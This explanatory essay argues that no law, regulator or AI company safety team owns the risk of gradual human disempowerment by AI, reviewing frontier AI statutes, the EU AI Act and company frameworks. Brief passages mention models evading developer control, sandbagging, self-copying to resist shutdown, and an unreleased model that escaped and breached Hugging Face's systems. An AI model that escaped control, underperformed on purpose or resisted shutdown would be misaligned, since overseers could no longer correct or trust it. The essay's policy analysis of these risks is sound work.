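# Why no institution is responsible for gradual human disempowerment by AI

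## What is gradual human disempowerment, and what would it mean for someone to be responsible for it?

Gradual human disempowerment is a possible future in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government because artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the work and makes more of the decisions that used to need people. Companies, governments and private citizens hand over these tasks because AI does them better or more cheaply, without any AI system seizing power. Eventually, people's wishes and decisions have little effect on what economies, cultures and governments do.

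*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the term. The same six researchers published a version that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences, as *Position* (2025). That title marks the paper as an argument for a view rather than a report of results. Disempowerment on the scale they describe is a forecast, and nobody has observed it.

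### Why economies and governments serve people at all

Economies, cultures and states now mostly produce things people want, such as coffee and schools. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and police has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders don't care about them. A dictator still needs people to staff the secret police, and they can refuse orders.

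The economy's dependence on people probably does more than deliberate steering to keep it serving them, and people may overlook this because nobody has ever lived without it. The economy relies on people as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

AI could weaken both ties at once. If machines do the work, people stop earning wages, so their purchases have less influence and their strikes have none. If tax revenue comes from AI profits, the state has less reason to care whether its citizens thrive. Culture could lose a safeguard too. Ideas used to need people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and select content could keep such a creed going without followers.

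The nearest existing case is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on oil or similar income and needs little from its taxpayers. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend towards authoritarian rule and that countries running on AI could too. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The argument depends heavily on how much work AI can take over. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually compete for those jobs too. If people remain better at a wide range of work, institutions will still depend on them, and the argument will be much weaker.

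The last step is about how the systems influence one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which leads to more favorable rules and then to more automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether one system can safely correct another, since a state that distributes AI wealth gains power over the people who depend on it.

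### One firm, followed through

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of Hammer Co., a hammer maker whose boss likes the staff and has known their families for years. Then a technology company brings out robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office, and a competitor buys them. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the boss has to automate or go out of business.

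Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a formal model of this squeeze and added a complication: workers who lose their jobs are also customers. In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes an amount ℓ of spending from the sector:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

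Here w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's goods, η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder with each further task. The firm keeps the whole saving s, but the lost spending is split equally among all N firms, so the firm loses only ℓ/N. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. The firms would earn the most as a group if each automated a smaller share, (s − ℓ)/k.

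In the paper's illustrative example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30% of lost wages are replaced. For the arithmetic, suppose also that there are ten firms and that w and k are both 100. Then s is 70 and ℓ is 35. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, though 35% would be best for the group. The table shows one firm's change in profit per job, compared with its profit if no firm automated.

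| | The nine rivals stop at 35% | The nine rivals go to 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stops at 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| The firm goes to 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

Going to 66.5% gives a manager a better result in both columns, so all ten managers do it, even if they can see the whole table. They all finish with 1.2 when they could have had 6.1.

This is a theoretical model with no empirical measurements. Its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their income in the sector, and they lose sales and profit but still make all the decisions. Only the structure of the trap carries over to disempowerment. Some executives talk as if their firms were in this trap. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within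 a year. His account deserves caution because he was explaining his own layoffs.

If the whole economy changes as the hammer trade did, former hammer-makers still live well in the milder outcome. Shares, benefits or a basic income support them, hammers cost almost nothing, and growth is strong. But the share of national income that goes to wages falls towards zero, AI systems choose the suppliers and place the investments, and more and more output goes to other machines. A former hammer-maker has a comfortable income but no economic leverage, because she cannot strike and her shopping is a tiny share of total demand. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment and counts it as an enormous loss even if living standards never drop.

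In absolute disempowerment she can no longer secure the basics. AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only people need because too few buyers remain. The paper describes a scenario in which entertainment might stay abundant and cheap while necessities become unaffordable. Whether the comfortable version becomes this one depends largely on whether the payments continue, and by then the people who live on them have little bargaining power left.

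People could also lose influence over government and culture. Elections might continue while ministers rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In the extreme case, citizens would live under rules they could not understand without a machine to explain them. The paper's example for culture is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate and more widely shared art than ever but have a marginal place in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in that position.

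Automation alone is not disempowerment, however far it goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost influence and have no realistic means of ever getting it back. By that standard, a firm that could rehire its workers or a parliament that could repeal its automation law has delegated a great deal but has not permanently lost influence.

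### No culprit and no event

Suppose all this happened and somebody looked for a person to blame. The boss of Hammer Co. broke no law, shoppers wanted cheap hammers, and the robot company sold a product that worked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in private life, where people let AI navigate, remember and decide for them, and each handover looks sensible on its own. Each act of delegation, in which someone lets an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have handled, is lawful, useful and small compared with the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process requires no plot by AI systems and no single breakthrough, so an inquiry would have no particular date to investigate.

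Researchers call this kind of danger structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural view in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), when analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate what this misses with the railways of 1914. On one well-known but still disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced European powers into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed.

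Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risk by asking whether the danger would shrink if one person or organisation behaved differently. Stopping an attacker makes misuse less likely, and a more careful engineer makes an accident less likely, but a structural risk stays roughly the same. Hammer Co. is an example, because if it keeps its workers, the trade automates anyway and Hammer Co. closes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already listed labour displacement among their examples, and they concluded that such risks call for coordinated changes in behaviour. Coordination requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance, and the political means to punish violations.

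The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a second distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, while accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total. In her 2040 scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have weakened societies by the time a cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Markets and public order break down, followed by peace between states.

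Gradual disempowerment builds up like the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes, but Kasirzadeh's path still ends in a sudden collapse. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the power can stay on, the economy can grow and the trains can run throughout, and nobody has an obvious moment at which to call a halt.

### How much of this has anyone seen?

The largest study with "disempowerment" in its title concerns something narrower than gradual human disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to look for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. The most common severe form, a serious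 potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, but the reason is unclear, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average.

The study measures the potential for disempowerment in single conversations and distinguishes this from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues predict. It is therefore not evidence for or against their forecast, except perhaps as a sign that people may not object to the early stages.

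Jedlička (2026) criticises the forecast in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. He finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and that nobody organises, votes in protest or changes their mind as society slides towards catastrophe. Societies have usually put up more opposition to disruptive technology, so he thinks the scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written. The criticism is fair but not decisive. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. Their answer, that pressure in one system spreads to the others, explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would win, only that the future could go in more ways than the scenarios allow. An institution with the job of watching for disempowerment would be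 one of the checks he finds missing from them.

### Five tests of ownership

Risk managers call whoever is responsible for a risk its "risk owner". The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, takes its definition of the term from an international standard: "Person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". An institution can have one of these without the other.

British banking regulation before 2013 is a good example. The UK government's *A new approach to financial regulation*, a consultation of July 2010, found that the Bank of England had a statutory obligation for financial stability but no tools to meet it. The Treasury maintained the legal framework but had no clear responsibility in a crisis. No institution had the job of watching the system as a whole. Yet an outsider asking who was responsible for financial stability would have got a confident answer.

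An institution owns gradual disempowerment to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. Its mandate names the problem. Its statute, charter or terms of reference list the loss of human influence to AI as its business. General words such as "safety" or "innovation" are not enough, because staff can spend a whole career on those without touching the subject.
2. It has the information, including the legal right or practical means to get data from companies and departments that would prefer to keep it.
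3. It has staff and money for this work in particular, beyond a single project.
4. It has a duty to report, at set intervals, to somebody who must respond. Permission to publish is weaker.
5. It has power to act: to make a rule, levy a charge, block a decision or order a change.

A body that passes the first four tests but lacks the power to act is a monitor, which must measure the problem and report on it while others decide what to do. A body that passes all five is an owner and can act. Britain created an owner for systemic financial risk. According to the Financial Stability Board, which reviews national financial rules, a new framework took effect on 1 April 2013 with a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England to "monitor and respond to systemic risks". The reform followed a banking crisis, and gradual disempowerment may never cause a comparable crisis.

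Several institutions could also share the job of monitoring. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and pool their data, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. She worries about blind spots between separate ways of classifying AI risk, and a network could reproduce them unless one member is responsible for combining the results. That member would also have to decide what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures of human influence in the economy, culture and politics.

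A monitor's usefulness depends on who reads its reports. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that measurement without action will not be enough, and a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas supports her. In the model, every firm has perfect information and still automates too much, and voluntary agreements among the firms collapse. Of the six remedies tested, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the share of the lost spending that falls on other firms, brought automation down to the level that was best for the firms as a group. In that model, a monitor could help by reporting to a parliament willing to tax the firms, but not by reporting to the firms themselves.

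## Why do AI laws and regulators not cover it?

Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union already had one. Legislators wrote these laws with very large dangers in mind, so the laws are the obvious place to look for an institution responsible for gradual disempowerment.

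AI laws mostly share four elements: a regulated actor, a prohibited act or dangerous capability, an identifiable harm, and a causal link between the act and the harm. A food poisoning case similarly needs a restaurant, a contaminated meal, a sick customer, and evidence that the meal caused the sickness, and it fails if any one of these is missing.

### Fifty people, a billion dollars, one incident

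California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", and the full definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model", and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

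- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

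Legislators also excluded any risk from lawful activity of the federal government. Nor does a fall in the value of shares count as property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the final hearings.

New York and Illinois adopted almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

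The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions as California's law, including its thresholds, single-incident requirement, three kinds of conduct and exemption for the federal government. The Illinois House passed its bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so this way of defining the danger has support from both parties. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together now work as a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. If so, the nearest thing the United States has to a national law on frontier AI does not cover problems outside this definition.

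The choice of agencies fits the definition. California gave the job to its emergency services office, Illinois to its emergency management and homeland security agency, and New York to a new office inside its financial regulator. Two of the three recipients prepare for disasters, so their staff will reasonably expect to hear about disasters.

### The European Union's wider wording

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or "the society as a whole". The definition does not require a specific number of deaths, amount of financial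 loss or type of incident. Recital 110, which explains the purpose of the rules, adds effects on democratic processes and economic security (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*).

A slow loss of human influence over the economy and government is a risk to society as a whole. The legal wording "society as a whole" is therefore the best evidence against the claim that no AI law covers gradual disempowerment. The claim holds only if the duties attached to that wording turn out to be weak.

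The code of practice sets out those duties in detail. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, its independent chairs describe it as a voluntary tool that gives companies one way to meet their obligations under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models for foreseeable harms.

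Every company that signs the code must analyse four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition doesn't cover a situation where people can still switch off any particular model but can't run a bank or a ministry without one.

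The company identifies any systemic risks beyond the four through an open-ended process. It lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic, based on five broad types, the fifth of which is "Risks to society as a whole". The code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The company then considers the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic risks from its own model.

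The heavier duties apply only to risks that pass this stage. For each one, the company must write scenarios, gather evidence, estimate the probability and severity, monitor the model after release and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must fix it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. A company can avoid these duties by putting gradual disempowerment on the first list and then concluding that it is not a systemic risk from this model. It must describe its process for identifying risks in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but it has no specific duty to reach or defend a view about disempowerment.

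The code lists six characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic, and gradual disempowerment arguably has four. It grows with what models can do and with how many people use them, it could set off other risks, and it would be hard to reverse. It fits the other two poorly, because they describe risks that emerge quickly and risks in which a few actors or events do disproportionate damage, but a risk can be systemic without them.

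The greater difficulty is that the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Sorting job applications or drafting routine letters does not obviously need such capabilities.

Some parts of the code could apply to gradual disempowerment. Signatories accept that they should consider extrapolated adoption rates when they identify systemic risks, and the code's list of risk sources includes the number of businesses using a model. A determined AI Office could press companies on these passages.

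The code's drafters could have named more risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review, found 13 categories, including irreversible changes to human society, although it did not judge how plausible each risk was. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the code's first draft, the AI company Hugging Face objected to examining a model while ignoring its context. This objection is especially relevant to disempowerment, which depends on what thousands of users do with a model.

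### One case, run through each law

Suppose that between 2027 and 2037 thousands of firms and public agencies hand most of their hiring, lending and drafting to AI. Software rejects most job applicants before anyone reads their applications. Banks approve or refuse loans based on a model's score. Officials sign letters, guidance and draft regulations they have only skimmed. Every organisation obeys the law, and most customers get faster service. By 2037 few people in these organisations could do the work themselves, and what people want has much less effect on who gets a job, who gets credit and what the rules are.

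California's law does not regulate the employers, banks or agencies, because they don't train frontier models, but it may regulate their suppliers. If every tool in the case runs on a frontier model from a covered company, the causal link is easier to establish than one might expect, since a company that supplies thousands of hiring departments does "materially contribute" to the change. An earlier version of the RAISE Act was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor".

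The case involves neither an act nor a harm that the law covers. Rejecting a job applicant is not a crime when a manager does it, so it does not count as a dangerous act when a model does it unsupervised. Nobody has died, no buildings have been destroyed, and there was no incident. The federal agencies in the case are not covered at all, because their lawful activity is exempt.

Small changes to the definition would not make it cover gradual disempowerment. If legislators deleted the words "single incident", the state could count deaths over ten years, and long-term unemployment might have contributed to more than 50 in that time. The list of three acts would still exclude those deaths. If legislators deleted the list as well, the state would have to show that one developer's models caused the deaths, rather than a recession or a rival's product. Even then, the law would cover only the deaths.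 A healthy rejected applicant living on benefits in an economy that no longer needs her has suffered none of the harms in the definition. Legislators would have to add the loss of human influence to the law as a new kind of harm.

The RAISE Act and SB 315 give the same result, with small differences. From 2028 the New York office must publish an annual report that includes "any developments relevant to the purposes" of the law, and Illinois has a similar requirement from 2029. An official could discuss delegation under that heading, though the laws' purposes concern catastrophic risk. In California, the emergency office's annual report covers only incidents. The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

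Only Illinois requires outside audits. The auditors will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. A developer with a good plan against biological weapons could pass its audit every year even if its models took over most hiring decisions in Chicago.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover gradual disempowerment poorly because they link risk to advanced capabilities and focus on one company's model. If one provider withdrew its model, employers would switch to another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this pattern to identify structural risk. The strongest remedy in the EU's code of practice, keeping a model off the market, has little effect on such risk.

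The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, which come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment than anything in the American laws. They cover AI systems that recruit staff or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and employers and banks must assign competent staff to do so. These duties fall on the right organisations and apply before anyone proves a harm. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, they will apply to each system separately, so every bank in Europe could comply while nearly all lending followed AI scores. The high-risk list also leaves out most AI use in office drafting.

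| Law | Status in October 2026 | Closest wording to the problem | Where the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user | No listed act, no qualifying harm, no single incident |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same, plus a yearly report on relevant developments | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same, plus yearly outside audits | The same |
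| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Risks to "the society as a whole" | The link to one model's most advanced capabilities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 | Human oversight of hiring and credit systems | Each system complies; no duty concerns the total |

### Government institutes and the White House accord

Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and directed it towards serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its researchers also study how AI systems persuade people and how people come to rely on them emotionally, which is relevant to human influence at the individual level.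 But the institute has no statutory powers and needs companies' agreement to access their models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Under the remit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in June 2025, it works with companies on voluntary standards and tests, and it evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A forecast about office work over the next few decades does not describe a demonstrable risk in that sense. Both institutes have technical staff and some access to models, but neither has a mandate that mentions gradual disempowerment.

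The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Its voluntary, legally unenforceable terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Better controls inside six companies would matter a great deal against a rogue model, but they would not change how a bank in Ohio decides on loans, and no employer, bank or agency that uses AI is a party to the accord.

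### The regulators who hold a slice

Older regulators do have power over the organisations in the case. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which existing agencies have long experience with.

Labour and equality regulators can act if a hiring system rejects women more often than men without good reason, or if a company dismisses staff without the notice and consultation that the law requires. These rules protect individual workers from specific wrongs, so a company can comply with them and still automate a whole department.

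Data protection authorities come closest to regulating the delegation of decisions to machines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as such a decision when lenders rely heavily on it. But the right has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that national law permits. It also doesn't apply when a loan officer gives real consideration to each score, and the authorities have no duty to ask what proportion of all lending still involves a loan officer.

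Competition authorities look for a dominant supplier or an agreement that harms customers. Several AI companies competing to sell hiring software is the outcome competition law is meant to produce. The law could even obstruct a remedy. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the firms would all earn more if they all automated less. If real firms signed an agreement to do so, they would probably break Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. The model predicts that such an agreement would collapse anyway, so the legal obstacle may matter little in practice, but competition authorities are clearly not responsible for this problem.

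Media regulators oversee part of culture. In Britain, Ofcom must review the rules on media ownership at least every three years, and so monitors one kind of influence. But those rules concern who owns newspapers and broadcasters, so a newspaper with an independent owner and no human writers would raise no ownership problem.

All of these bodies have specialist staff, and most can demand information and impose penalties. But they fail the first of the five tests of ownership, mandate, and no law requires any of them to combine its part of the problem with the others.

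### Why legislators write laws around events

There are good reasons for the provisions that exclude gradual disempowerment. One is legal certainty, because a company needs to know whether a law covers it before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA) requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether a company could tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders could check it. A computing threshold does well on all three criteria, but a test such as "reduces human influence" would do badly.

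Proof is another obstacle. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, makes a false statement about risk or breaks its own framework. A court can decide each of these with documents and dates. A complaint about the ten-year case would be hard to write, because the attorney general would have to pick a defendant out of thousands, pick a year, and put a number on the influence people had lost by then.

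The last reason is the wish to limit official discretion. Lawyers at Akerman compare SB 315 to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves judgement to the public. On its face, SB 315 gives Illinois no power to decide which models or outputs are good or bad. California's legislators also limited official discretion, under pressure from business groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what they gave up to meet opponents' concerns, including independent audits, a maximum penalty of $10 million and the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Legislators did not remove gradual disempowerment during these negotiations, though. SB 1047, the stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was also about catastrophic harm.

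Official discretion is a more serious concern here than in most areas of AI policy. An official who could decide that a society had delegated too much to AI could overrule almost any hiring decision or software purchase. If this power extended to culture, the government could judge which books and newspapers were human enough. People who fear losing human influence over the state should be slow to create such a power.

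Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions chase visible crises and neglect slow structural problems until they lose the staff who could deal with those problems. In his simulations, standard safeguards delay irreversible disempowerment from 15–20 years to 25–35 but don't prevent it. He built the model without data, so these figures are not a reliable forecast. His general point about attention is plausible, and it fits the legislative findings in SB 53, which mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

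Neither explanation means that laws must be triggered by specific events. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US government limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air, and a state has to make a plan when one of its areas exceeds those limits, even if nobody has proved that a particular polluter made a particular person ill. This works because people can agree on what to measure, and no such measure yet exists for human influence. The objections about certainty, proof and discretion are also mainly objections to punishing people, so they would matter less for a body that only measured delegation to AI and published the results.

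## Why do the safety teams at AI companies not cover it?

Frontier developers know more than any regulator about what their models can do, and they can hold a model back before anyone uses it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published documents describing which dangers their safety staff work on. None of these documents assigns anyone to watch for gradual disempowerment, though the reasons differ by company.

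### Google DeepMind names the category and sets it aside

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's researchers plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the dangers into four areas. Misuse is a user deliberately getting an AI system to do harm, misalignment is a system knowingly acting against its developer's intent, and a mistake is harm that a system causes without realising it. The fourth area is structural risk, which the paper defines much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did.

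Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, a category the researchers leave out of the paper's scope. They reason that the category is much bigger than the others and that each risk in it often needs its own approach. They also consider these risks "much harder for an AI developer to address", because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. The researchers knew about these risks, since Dafoe himself is one of the paper's thirty contributors.

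Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and staged release, to make severe ones unlikely. They make no such claim about structural risks, which they leave out because a developer is badly placed to deal with them, and that is a reason for somebody else to take them on.

The researchers do expect some of their technical work to help. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments could require models to meet loosely worded standards. For example, a parliament might require AI advisers to give officials several options with reasons, but no single recommendation. Someone outside the AI companies would still have to decide that the standard was needed and write it.

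### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to a binding rule, because it determines which capabilities OpenAI tests for and what safeguards it requires before release. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. These rest on a definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage".

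The table applies the criteria to both outcomes from the hammer-maker example, the one in which people are comfortable (relative disempowerment) and the one in which they cannot secure the basics (absolute disempowerment).

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "a causal pathway for a severe harm", enabled by frontier AI | Fails, because the harm is not severe as defined | Passes, though people dispute the forecast |
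| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Fails | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible route to harm on the scale above | Probably fails | Passes |
| Net new | Tools from around 2021 could not produce the outcome | Passes | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Passes if permanent | Passes if permanent |

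The comfortable outcome does not meet the severity criterion because nobody dies and the economy grows. A critic could try to count lost wages as economic damage. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a fall of one percentage point in the labour share would cost workers about $300 billion a year, which is on the scale of harm OpenAI counts as severe. But the owners of the machines would gain what the workers lost, and most economists would call that a transfer, not damage.

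Gradual disempowerment could meet OpenAI's requirement that a risk be either instantaneous or irremediable. The process is far too slow to be instantaneous, but permanent disempowerment is irremediable by definition. One could object that a parliament can still change course at any point before disempowerment becomes permanent, but the harms in OpenAI's existing categories are also preventable before they happen. An engineered pandemic, for example, is preventable until somebody releases the pathogen.

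Measurability is a more serious obstacle. A test can show that a model could do a payroll clerk's job, but not how many employers will use it for that, or whether the clerks will find other work. But the criterion concerns only the potential for harm, which comes from the ability to replace people. OpenAI already measures that ability for one occupation. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would. The company could write similar thresholds for accountants or civil servants. It picked researchers because faster AI research could produce new dangers more quickly than staff can handle them.

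OpenAI could also act without changing the criteria. The framework has a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not qualify for tracking. Current categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. For each, OpenAI commits to study how the harm could happen, improve the measurements, and publish summaries where feasible. A category for AI replacing human judgement would fit this tier reasonably well and would give someone at OpenAI a reason to work on the problem.

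OpenAI's handling of persuasion suggests that it prefers to move such risks out of its Preparedness Framework. The first version tracked a model's ability to persuade people, which was probably the part of that version closest to human influence over culture and politics. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but denies that this excuses OpenAI.

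### Did the 2026 rewrite change the criteria?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to a breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model and to the company's conclusion that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

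The announced changes follow from those events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, more alignment work and tighter security, which the revised framework will bring together across training and deployment. The post does not change the five criteria. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra in *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed structured safety documents for each frontier training run in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said it was still working on a framework for them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

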